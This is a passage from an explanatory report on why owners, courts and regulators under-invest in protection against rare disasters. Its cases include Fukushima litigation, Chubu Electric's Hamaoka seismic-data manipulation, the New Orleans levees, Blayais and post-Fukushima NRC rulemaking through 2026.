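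Tokai-2, about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, shows that even an unfinished upgrade can make a large difference. Its owner had raised the design tsunami from 4.9 to 5.7 metres and begun to protect the two pits that held the seawater pumps. Workers finished a new 6.1-metre wall around the pump area on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. They had sealed the gaps around the pipes in one pit but not yet in the other.

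The earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the sea rose to about 5.4 metres. Water came through the unsealed gaps and disabled a pump that cooled one of the three emergency generators. The sealed pit stayed dry, so the other two generators kept running and powered the reactor's cooling. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Tokai-2 would almost certainly have lost all three generators without the upgrade.

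Tokai-2 shows that a company on the same coast could find a weak point, start with modest work and benefit before the work was complete. The same seals might not have held at Fukushima Daiichi, because the tsunami at Tokai-2 was less than half as high and never reached the main buildings.

### What "foreseeable" meant in court

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so evacuees can claim against TEPCO without showing that anyone could have foreseen the tsunami. Foreseeability matters mainly in cases against the state or individual executives.

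Public prosecutors declined to charge Tepco's executives over the accident, but a citizens' panel overruled them. State-appointed lawyers then prosecuted three former executives for negligence over the deaths of 44 people, mostly elderly or sick patients forced to evacuate, and injuries to 13 others. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. According to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*, the judge said it would be "impossible to operate a nuclear plant" if operators had to predict every possible tsunami. An appeal court upheld the acquittals in 2023, and the Supreme Court made those of Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro final in March 2025. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October.

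The Supreme Court knew about the 15.7-metre calculation, but it did not consider the government's 2002 assessment to be information that would make executives recognise a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. The legal scholar Masahide Maeda sets out the reasons in a commentary on the decision, *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025). The assessment lacked generally accepted supporting evidence, its producers had given it low grades for reliability, and neither nuclear regulators nor local disaster planners had fully adopted it.

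It also mattered that the prosecution argued TEPCO should have shut the plant down until a sea wall or watertight doors were complete, rather than trying to prove that these would have been ready in time. The appeal court replied that a shutdown is a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it requires a correspondingly strong warning.

Shareholders had more success at first. They sued five former executives on TEPCO's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen (about $90 billion). The sum covered 7.1 trillion for compensating victims, 4.6 trillion for decontamination and 1.6 trillion for decommissioning and contaminated water. The court found the 2002 assessment scientifically credible and thought it highly probable that timely measures would have prevented the accident. It did not hold the fifth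 executive liable because his failure to act began only in about July 2010, when it may already have been too late to prevent the accident.

The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025. It accepted that a severe accident could threaten the whole country, but said judges must weigh this against the duty to supply electricity. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced the equivalent of about 23% of demand in its area. In the court's view, executives break their duty only if a tsunami was foreseeable enough to oblige them to act. JURIST reports that the presiding judge did not consider the 2002 assessment a sufficient basis. In March 2026, *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* still listed this as the latest ruling in the shareholders' case.

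Claims against the state have also failed because nobody had shown that government orders would have prevented the accident. The Tokyo High Court held this in January 2024, regardless of whether the 2002 assessment made the tsunami foreseeable. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, the court also found that nobody could have foreseen that a repeat of the 869 earthquake would flood the site. Prevention is hard to prove because a wall built only where TEPCO's calculation put the water above ground level would have left the front of Units 1 to 4 unprotected.

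In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee lawsuits, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that in October a Sendai court again ordered the company to pay compensation. These rulings did not change the legal test for executives' liability.

The criminal prosecutors had argued for a stricter standard, under which judges would assess the warning on scientific grounds alone. They said that if public attitudes counted at all, the relevant one was that a nuclear plant must never release radioactive material because of a natural disaster that current science can reasonably predict. Maeda replies that science can't determine which failures deserve punishment, because that is a judgement about values.

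A demand for strong evidence can nevertheless excuse almost any inaction, because warnings about very rare events are usually uncertain. An operator can point out that regulators have not adopted the warnings, and the regulators can wait for a scientific consensus. A company that refers the question to a committee prolongs the uncertainty that protects it. Maeda compares the case with a 2005 train derailment that killed 106 people. The Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that most railways had not installed automatic braking on curves either, which suggests that a company can defend itself by pointing to the same neglect across its industry.

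The courts had reasons to be careful. Almost any disaster looks predictable afterwards, and it would be harsh to imprison people for doubting a forecast that many experts also doubted. But if a drastic precaution requires a strong warning, as the appeal court reasoned, a weaker warning should be enough to require a cheap one.

If an accident would cost roughly the 13.3 trillion yen awarded in 2022, TEPCO's 2004 estimate of about a 1 in 100,000 chance per year implies an expected loss of 133 million yen a year. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the expected loss was 13.3 billion yen a year. An executive who thought there was a 10% chance that the higher figure was right should have been willing to spend more than a billion yen a year on preventing the accident. That might have justified watertight rooms, even if it didn't justify closing the plant.

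Supreme Court Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals but suggested that the prosecution could have based its negligence charge on the executives' failure to promptly report the 2008 calculation to the government. The prosecution had not charged them on that basis, so the courts never ruled on it. The executives could have reported the calculation without believing the forecast or agreeing to build anything, and the regulator would then have had the result almost three years earlier.

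## Why do owners and governments stop short when more would pay?

Van Dantzig's formula includes every loss from a flood, whoever suffers it. But the people who decide how much protection to build usually bear only part of that loss, so they may choose too little even if they know the right probabilities and calculate correctly.

### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose a company worth €1 billion runs a chemical plant where an accident would cause €100 billion of damage. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected loss is €10 million a year. But an accident would bankrupt the company, and the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their own expected loss is only €100,000 a year. A safety system that costs €1 million a year and cuts the risk by 90% would reduce society's expected loss by €9 million a year. The shareholders would turn it down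 because it would reduce their own expected loss by only €90,000 a year.

The same thing happens if the danger is a flood and the company builds its own wall, with the same costs and probabilities as the invented dyke. If the company counts the whole €100 billion loss, the best wall adds 3.19 metres and lets the sea in about once in 150,000 years. The best wall adds only 1.19 metres if the company counts just its own €1 billion, and the sea then gets in about once in 1,500 years. The extra two metres would cost €100 million and cut expected future losses by about €2.1 billion, of which the shareholders would gain about €21 million.

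The legal economist Steven Shavell (1986) analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, named after people who cannot pay what a court orders. They take too little care and have little reason to buy full insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on their victims. A government can tell the company how high to build. It can also make insurance compulsory, but an insurer may not be able to cover €100 billion either.

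Managers have even less at stake than shareholders. A manager who stays for ten years has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the accident, while the cost of preventing it appears in the accounts every year. Rivals that spend less on prevention may also take the company's customers, and AI developers face the same pressure. None of this matters much for small accidents, because a company can pay for the damage in full.

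### The cap on nuclear liability

American law limits what reactor owners have to pay for an accident. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor, and manufacturers did not want to build reactors without more protection. The government added $500 million of its own and capped liability at the total.

Owners now provide the money themselves. Each buys $500 million of liability insurance per site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large commercial reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus 5% for legal costs, payable in instalments of about $25 million per reactor a year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, the total comes to about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, but has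 not set any money aside. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

An accident that did $100 billion of damage would therefore leave about $84 billion with no guaranteed source of payment. The owner at fault would pay the same $166 million per reactor as every other owner. It would also lose the reactor, which may be a stronger reason to be careful than the liability.

Defenders of the Act point out that a small owner would go bankrupt long before it had paid $16 billion, so its victims would get far more from the shared fund than from an unlimited right to sue. Victims also don't have to prove negligence after a serious release, and a single federal court can handle their claims. Because every owner pays for an accident at any plant, owners have a reason to watch one another. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in 1978, when it upheld the cap in *Duke Power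 Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*.

The argument is weaker for an owner worth more than the fund, because the cap protects wealth that victims could otherwise have claimed. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, the Congressional Budget Office (2008) valued this subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year. That figure depends on the estimated chance of a very large accident, the least reliable number in the calculation.

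Removing the liability cap would not solve the problem by itself. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but TEPCO could not have met its obligations after the Fukushima disaster without government finance. If owners cannot pay for the worst accidents, liability gives them too little reason to guard against those accidents, so regulators have to require the protection.

### What voters reward

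Governments answer to the people who would suffer the loss, which might lead them to protect more fully. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) tested this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. Using records from more than 3,000 American counties and the results of the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they compared how support for the president's party changed in counties that received more or less federal disaster spending, taking account of the disaster damage in each county.

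Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but they found no such reward for spending on preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

They also compared later damage in counties that had received different amounts of preparedness money, and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. This is an average for past projects, and officials may have chosen the best ones first, so the next dollar could prevent less. In a 2019 study, *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, the National Institute of Building Sciences estimated the benefit of federal grants at $6 per dollar. More spending would pay for itself even if the return were well below that.

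The evidence on voters has limits. Presidents may send relief where they expect it to win votes, and the effect of that targeting is hard to separate from voters' gratitude. Preparedness spending was also so small that a modest reward for it would be hard to detect. A German case gives some support to the finding on relief. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) estimated that the government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002, a month before a national election, raised the governing party's vote in the affected areas by 7 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election in 2005.

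Voters can see a relief payment, but they can't identify the houses that flood protection saved. A politician who funds a stronger levee may also leave office before the extra strength is needed.

### Misjudging rare dangers

People often neglect protection even when the loss would be their own. In *The Ostrich Paradox*, Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther (2017) attribute this to six biases:

- **Myopia:** people weigh the immediate cost against only the next few years of benefit.
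- **Amnesia:** they forget past disasters too quickly.
- **Optimism:** they think a loss is less likely to happen to them than to others.
- **Inertia:** they leave things as they are when unsure what to do.
- **Simplification:** they consider only some of the relevant facts, and may treat a small probability as zero.
- **Herding:** they copy their neighbours.

Take a household that could spend €2,000 on flood-proofing and save an average of €200 a year. Over 25 years, discounted at 3%, the savings are worth about €3,500. A myopic owner who looks only three years ahead sees less than €600 and keeps the money. (An owner who plans to sell in three years might be right to do the same, unless buyers will pay more for a protected house.)

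Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) found in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* that the typical household kept its flood policy for only two to four years. Many presumably felt they had paid for nothing because no flood had come.

Meyer and Kunreuther recommend designing policies around the biases, since warning people about them does little. A long-term loan can spread the cost of flood-proofing so that the yearly payment is lower than the yearly saving. Officials can also state the chance of a flood over 25 years instead of one year, because people are less likely to treat the larger number as zero.

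### Building behind the levee

Communities tend to build up the land behind levees, a pattern researchers call the levee effect. The American geographer Gilbert White drew attention to it in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945).

Suppose a levee protects property worth €100 million and reduces the chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100 per year. The expected loss falls from €5 million to €1 million a year. If the levee attracts so much building that the property is worth €600 million, the expected loss rises to €6 million a year, more than before the levee. It takes more building to cancel the benefit of stronger protection. The invented dyke makes floods about 150 times rarer, so the property behind it would have to become about 150 times as valuable.

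People gain from living and working near a river, so the new buildings have benefits as well as costs. The buildings become a problem when those people do not pay for the risk they add, or when nobody raises the levee to match it.

Officials sometimes count on this growth when they justify a project. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the Army Corps of Engineers planned new defences for the city. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reports that 79% of the expected benefits came from future development that the defences would make possible. A levee planned on that basis will have much more development behind it when it fails.

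### Hamaoka's earthquake figures

Even a government that wants the right level of protection has to rely on someone's estimate of the hazard. At Japan's Hamaoka nuclear plant, the estimate came from Chubu Electric Power, which expected to save about 260 billion yen a year by restarting its reactors, according to The Straits Times' *Japan regulator to pause review of Chubu Electric nuclear plant, seeks report*. Each month of delay cost the company about 22 billion yen.

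The plant stands on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Chubu shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. It applied in 2014 to restart Unit 4 and in 2015 to restart Unit 3. The company had to satisfy Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) about the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand.

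Engineers estimate this partly by simulating earthquakes. Each simulation produces a different pattern of shaking, or wave, depending on the conditions they assume. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 waves and used the one closest to their average. In September 2023, after a nine-year review, the NRA accepted a figure of 1,200 gal (about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity), Xinhua reports.

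Chubu had in fact generated many sets of 20 waves and picked the set it wanted. According to a Kyodo report in Japan Today, the company admitted doing this at least 105 times between 2012 and fiscal 2021. In at least three cases in fiscal 2018, employees chose the wave first and then found 19 others that made it look average.

Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated waves average 1,000 gal and typically differ from that by 200. The average of 20 waves will typically differ from 1,000 by only about 45. But someone who generates 50 sets of 20 and keeps the set with the lowest average will end up with about 900. Choosing the wave first allows a larger reduction, because one can start from a wave of 700 gal and look for others close to it. A regulator who sees only the final 20 waves will find nothing wrong with them.

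A whistleblower told the NRA about the practice in February 2025, AP (2026) reports. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that people inside Chubu had raised it in 2019 and 2021, but senior management dismissed their warnings. After the NRA's staff began questioning the company in May 2025, employees overwrote some of the selected data to hide what they had done, according to Jiji Press. Chubu acknowledged the problem to the regulator that December and to the public in January 2026. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, later said, "I feel there was malicious intent", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International.

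A committee of outside lawyers published its findings on 14 September 2026. It found that at least 208 of 225 suspect ground-motion assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper conduct, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It could not judge the other 17 because too few documents survived.

The committee found that from 2017 some executives, including the president at the time, Satoru Katsuno, had reprimanded staff for delays in the review, but it did not find that executives had ordered the manipulation. According to the United Daily News, relaying Japanese coverage, the department responsible for the estimates had drawn up an unrealistic schedule and not told executives how critical the NRA was. Its staff believed that the plant was safe and that they were doing the right thing, and nobody independent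 checked their results.

The NRA was independent of Chubu and spent nine years on its review, but it did not see the waves the company had left out. A regulator could prevent this by running its own simulations, or by making companies register theirs in advance and hand over every result. The findings mean that nobody can rely on the approved figure for ground shaking at Hamaoka, though they do not establish how strong the shaking could be.

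Chubu withdrew its restart applications on the day the committee reported, and its president, Kingo Hayashi, and Katsuno, by then chairman, announced their resignations. No operator had previously withdrawn an application because of its own fraud, and Chubu would have to start any new application from scratch, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric in Tough Spot after N-Plant Data Fraud*.

The industry ministry imposed the first formal sanction on 6 November, when it ordered the company to improve its operations. Chubu then penalised 13 people and asked two of them to resign (CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*). It asked Katsuno to return half of six months' pay and a former head of the department to return half of two years' salary. On 1 December, Japanese media, citing unnamed sources, said that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the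 most serious of its four categories. Xinhua reported that the authorities expected to penalise the company by the end of the year.

### When fear leads to overspending

In a Sankei Shimbun column, the journalist Takaaki Ishii criticises Chubu's manipulation of the estimate but does not put all the blame on the company. He notes that, according to the committee, the NRA had asked for protection against very unlikely shaking that Chubu considered unrealistic. The committee accepted that one might weigh such demands against their social cost. If the NRA was asking for too much, Chubu needed to argue that openly. Instead, it changed the estimate, which hid the trade-off from the people who were supposed to judge it.

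Regulators and the public can ask for too much protection, especially when they are afraid. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 and $18. The probability hardly affected what people would pay when the outcome was frightening.

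John Mueller and Mark Stewart (2011) think that American spending after the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows the same neglect of probability. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, they put the increase in security spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it prevented 45% of the losses from terrorism. For attacks that do $100 million of damage each, the number that would otherwise have to succeed every year to justify the spending is

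75 billion / (0.45 × 100 million) ≈ 1,667

or more than four a day. The result depends on the size of the attack. If each one does $200 billion of damage, one every 14 months would be enough. That is still far more often than such attacks have happened, but the case against the spending is weaker for anyone who worries mainly about a nuclear bomb in a city.

Excessive caution can also kill people. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, causing at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities studied. That is more deaths than they attributed to the accident itself. Whether the shutdown was a mistake also depends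 on how much accident risk it removed, which is much harder to estimate.

The same people can neglect a risk before a disaster and fear it afterward. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood, but that the increase gradually disappeared over the following decade, even though the chance of another flood had probably changed little.

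## When do design standards change?

Governments, like households buying flood insurance, are most willing to pay for protection just after a disaster, when political support is strong and no one disputes that such an event is possible. That protection comes too late for the people the disaster killed, and engineers may design it for a repeat of the same event instead of something worse, as they did with Okushiri's first sea wall.

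A scheduled review can find a weakness before a disaster exposes it. NOAA, for example, intends to update its extreme-rainfall estimates at least every ten years, whether or not a dam has failed. But reviewers usually cannot build anything themselves, and an owner may accept their findings and still postpone the work.

New science can prompt a revision at any time, so the revision is easy to put off. Researchers publish an estimate, others dispute it, and no one has to decide by a set date. TEPCO had its 15.7-metre calculation for almost three years before the tsunami without acting on it.

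### New facilities and old ones

When regulators revise a standard, they have to decide whether it applies only to new facilities or also to existing ones. The designer of a new plant can put the backup generators on an upper floor at little extra cost. Moving them in an existing plant may require workers to cut through concrete while the reactor is shut down, and the plant has fewer years left to benefit from the change.

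Suppose an improvement removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident costing €10 billion, and so avoids an expected loss of €1 million a year. Without discounting, that comes to €60 million in a new plant that will run for 60 years, but only €15 million in an old one with 15 years left. If the work costs €5 million in the new plant and €30 million in the old one, it is worth doing only in the new one. A lower standard for old plants can therefore be reasonable. But if the owner of the old plant then gets a 20-year extension, the avoided loss rises to €35 million, and the work would have been worth doing.

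In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's backfit rule limits the changes that the commission can impose on existing plants. An owner must make a change, whatever it costs, if the plant needs it to comply with rules that already apply or to give the public adequate protection, which is the minimum the law requires. The commission can require any other change only if it would substantially increase overall protection and the increase would justify the cost.

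Suppose a reactor has 20 years left and an accident would cost $100 billion. A new pump that lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000 would avoid an expected loss of $60 million over that time, which would easily justify a cost of $20 million. A better alarm might lower the yearly chance by only 1 in 10 million. It would cost $100,000 and avoid an expected loss of $200,000, but the commission could hardly call the gain in protection substantial, so it could not require the alarm.

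The rule gives some certainty to owners, who invest billions on the basis of a licence, and it discourages regulators from adding requirements without checking that they help. But "adequate protection" has no single numerical definition, so the commissioners have discretion over which changes are necessary for it. This lets them control whether cost is considered, because it is considered only for changes they decide are not necessary.

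### New Orleans

Between 1965 and 2005, the planners of the New Orleans hurricane defences learned several times that they had underestimated the hazard, but they raised the design only once, after a hurricane had flooded the area. Woolley and Shabman reconstructed these decisions in *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (2008), a report for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which had designed and built the defences.

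In 1962 the Corps' New Orleans District proposed to protect the city against the "standard project hurricane", the worst storm it considered reasonably characteristic of the region. To define it, meteorologists plotted the severe hurricanes on record along the American coast and drew a curve around them, leaving out a few extreme cases. The Corps had adapted this method from its work on river floods. Because leaving out extreme storms was part of a national procedure, it is less likely that someone did so to make the New Orleans wall cheaper. The record for 400 miles of the Gulf coast contained only 42 hurricanes in 57 years.

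The Corps chose this storm to protect lives, not because a cost-benefit calculation favoured it. The choice looked generous at the time. The planners also estimated a "probable maximum hurricane", the worst they thought reasonably possible. Along a shipping channel southeast of the city, they expected a surge of 11.9 feet from the standard storm and 13.8 feet from the maximum one, not counting waves. They proposed levees 16 feet high.

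Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the New Orleans area in September 1965. It was about as intense as the standard project hurricane, but southeast of the city it raised the water higher than the planners had expected from such a storm. Two days after Congress authorised the project that October, the District Engineer wrote that a similar storm on a worse track would overtop the planned defences. Between 1966 and 1968 the Corps raised the design height by one to two feet. Construction had not started, so the change caused almost no delay.

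Hurricane Camille, in 1969, was much stronger but struck about 100 miles away. Its central pressure was lower than that of the planners' "maximum" hurricane, so a real storm had exceeded their worst case within four years of authorisation. The district's head of hydraulics pointed this out in a memo. Ten years later, the National Weather Service revised both design storms. The table gives central pressures in inches of mercury, and a lower figure means a stronger storm.

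| Storm | 1959 estimate | 1979 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard project hurricane | 27.6 | 27.35 |
| Probable maximum hurricane | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| Camille, as measured in 1969 | 26.84 | 26.84 |

The district kept designing for the 1959 storm. Its 1984 review mentioned the new standard storm but did not recalculate the surge, and it left out the new maximum storm, whose surge would have risen well above the walls. In 1990 the district was still using the old pressure to design floodwalls for the 17th Street Canal.

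Many of the walls were also lower than the designers intended. Engineers had measured their heights from a national reference level, assuming it matched the local sea level, but it was lower. The land was sinking as well. When surveyors corrected their benchmarks in the early 1980s, the district decided to keep using the old ones. It reasoned that switching halfway would give different parts of the city different levels of protection, and that rebuilding the finished parts would cost too much.

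By the early 1990s, the district knew in general terms that the finished system would not provide the protection Congress had authorised. A 1993 pilot study found that the 1979 storm would raise the surge by one to two feet on some tracks under one set of assumptions, but make little difference under another. The district wanted a better computer model before it asked for money. It spent 1995 to 2004 refining one, and Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005.

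The district had understandable reasons to keep postponing the decision. The estimated cost had grown from $80 million to more than $700 million, and local agencies were struggling to pay their 30% share. The Corps had expected to finish in the 1970s, and a redesign would have added years to the delay. The district also had no procedure requiring it to reassess the defences as evidence accumulated, and no funding to do so.

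Woolley and Shabman also found no record that the district had formally told Corps headquarters, Congress or local agencies before 2005 that the defences were increasingly likely to be too low. This silence is harder to excuse than the failure to build higher walls, because officials could have used the information to plan evacuations, restrict building or protect critical equipment even if nobody would pay for another foot of levee.

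Designing for a more severe storm might not have saved New Orleans from Katrina. Woolley and Shabman doubt that even a system built as originally intended would have prevented much of the flooding. Several canal walls broke before the water reached their tops, and extra height adds little protection when a wall is too weak. Katrina killed more than 1,600 people across the Gulf coast, counting the missing presumed dead, and caused about $28 billion of direct damage to property and infrastructure in greater New Orleans.

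The Corps then rebuilt the system to withstand a surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. This standard is easier to interpret than the standard project hurricane, which GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* likens to a fast-moving Category 3 storm. But it leaves about a 39% chance of a larger surge within 50 years. The Delta Commission had chosen a flood 100 times rarer as the standard for the Dutch coast. Because the land is sinking and the sea is rising, the Corps will have to keep raising the walls to maintain the 1% standard.

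### Blayais

The Blayais nuclear plant in south-western France had the regular reviews that New Orleans lacked. It stands on the Gironde estuary, which has had more than 200 recorded floods since 585. The designers set the ground 4.5 metres above the French reference level and built walls of 5.2 metres at the front of the site and 4.75 metres along the sides. In 1998 the plant's annual safety review concluded that the walls should be 5.7 metres high. The owner, Électricité de France (EDF), planned the work for 2000 but postponed it until 2002. On 29 November 1999, the regional authorities wrote to ask EDF why it had delayed the work.

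Four weeks later, on 27 December, a storm drove the incoming tide up the estuary, and the water rose to between 5.0 and 5.3 metres. All four reactors lost at least part of their outside power supply. The flood disabled emergency cooling pumps at Units 1 and 2, along with one of the two sets of pumps that supplied Unit 1 with essential cooling water. The other set kept working, and the flood had no measurable effect on radiation levels. A 5.7-metre wall would have been higher than the water, though waves might still have come over it.

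French safety experts then checked the rest of the country's reactors and found that five other plants stood too low. Until then, the rules had required operators to consider only five causes of flooding, such as river floods and storm surges. A new method added eight more, including wind-driven waves, heavy rain on the site and rising groundwater, and covered realistic combinations of them. The upgrades cost about €110 million. EDF raised the walls at Blayais to 8 metres and sealed openings where water could get in. The German government ordered a check of its own plants.

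All this happened more than a decade before Fukushima. A near miss was enough to change standards in France, where it had frightened people, but TEPCO did not take similar precautions. People in New Orleans had likewise learned less from Hurricane Camille than they would have if it had hit their city.

### American reactors after Fukushima

The Fukushima disaster in Japan prompted regulators in the United States to act. In July 2011, a task force of senior Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff reported that American reactors posed no imminent danger but recommended a long list of improvements, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). In March 2012, the commission ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power, which owners did partly by buying portable backup equipment. It also told them to re-evaluate their flood and earthquake hazards using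 current data and methods.

Many of the new estimates were higher than the old ones. About two-thirds of the plants faced flood hazards beyond their original design, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new flood height for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original design level. POWER Magazine reports that the NRC told 33 plants to study their earthquake risk in detail because the new hazard estimates exceeded their design basis. Nobody could rely on the original calculations any longer, although the plants would not necessarily fail in such events, since many have safety margins.

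By 2016 the NRC's staff had drafted a rule requiring owners to protect the backup equipment against the newly estimated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners removed that requirement, along with others on communications, staffing and drills, and approved the rest of the rule by three votes to two. The three Republicans voted in favour and the two Democrats against, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

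*Staff Requirements*, by the commission's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2019), records the majority's reasons. Most of the safety improvements had been in place since the end of 2016. The majority thought that the 2012 orders already ensured adequate protection and that no new information had changed that. Extra requirements for training, drills and staffing therefore had to pass the ordinary backfit test, and the majority saw no basis for thinking they would substantially increase protection.

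The majority did not dispute the new flood and earthquake estimates but dealt with them separately, leaving the staff to decide plant by plant whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence because of them. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, connects the decision with a wider effort to ensure that the commission applied the backfit rule properly.

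Commissioner Jeff Baran called the decision "a complete U-turn" in a letter to senators that the NRC published. He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found updated standards necessary for adequate protection. No one who commented publicly on the proposed rule, even from industry, had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the actual hazards at each site. Baran also argued that the plant-by-plant process was never meant to replace a general rule. Owners could now store their emergency pumps and generators in places protected only against the old, lower flood level.

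There is a good argument for deciding plant by plant. A new estimate one inch above the old one calls for a different response from one that is 25 feet higher, and a uniform rule might waste money where the increase is only an inch. But deciding this way also shifts the burden of acting from the owners to the NRC. The staff's draft would have required every owner to protect the equipment unless the NRC granted an exception. Without that requirement, each plant stays as it is until the NRC makes a case for changing it.

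Baran's objection is strongest for the backup equipment, because owners had bought it for events beyond the design basis. Moving a generator to higher ground is also much cheaper than raising a reactor. The rule the majority approved cost only about $110,000 per site, because the owners had already done nearly everything it required.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*, Executive Order 14300 gave the commission 9 months to propose new rules and 18 months to complete them. The aim was to license reactors faster and at lower cost.

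The NRC issued its main proposal on reactor licensing on 1 July 2026. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would "strip out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", as quoted in POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The commission would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in its regulations so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The proposal would also make it harder for the commission to order changes to an approved design during construction.

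No final version of the proposal had appeared by 24 November 2026, a day after the order's 18-month deadline. Nieh said in July that the commissioners would probably review one around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The commission has completed some smaller reforms. In October it let applicants reuse safety data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes this as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. In November the commission published new deadlines for contested licensing hearings.

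Another November rule will affect how standards change. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts, can currently recommend new regulations and receive a reply within 90 days. It will lose that power in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). It will also stop reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years, and the commission will no longer have to send it applications to renew reactor licences. The committee's chairman supports the rule, and the commission can still ask for the committee's advice, but the committee will have fewer ways to raise new science with the commission without being asked.

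On 21 July 2026, a federal appeals court considered a challenge to the environmental study that the NRC uses when it renews reactor licences. The Sierra Club and Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, argued that the study neglected the effects of ageing equipment and a changing climate on severe accidents. Down To Earth's *US court backs Nuclear Regulatory Commission on aging reactors* (2026) reports that the three judges unanimously sided with the commission.

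The NRC explained that storms and floods generally add much less to a plant's accident risk than earthquakes and fires do. If they account for 2% of the total risk, doubling their contribution raises the total by only 2%. This is a sensible reason not to spend much on climate models, but it assumes that risk rises smoothly with water levels. At a plant where damage would become abruptly worse just above the design flood, a small rise in water levels could increase the risk far more.

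The commission also pointed out that its safety rules already require plants to withstand natural events. That is less reassuring if a plant meets the rules using a decades-old flood estimate. The court did not have to settle this, because the case concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the judges held that they must defer to the commission's decision not to study the matter further as long as it was reasonable, but they did not find that the plants could withstand future storms.

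### Too strict or too lax?

Supporters of the reforms argue that the old rules cost a great deal and sometimes added very little safety. During construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the builders needed the NRC's approval for design changes that the commission now says may not have been important to safety. The NRC also wants to replace the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" with explicit numerical limits. Its officials say the principle has led to open-ended demands at very low doses. Delays can also do harm if people burn more fossil fuel while they wait for a reactor.

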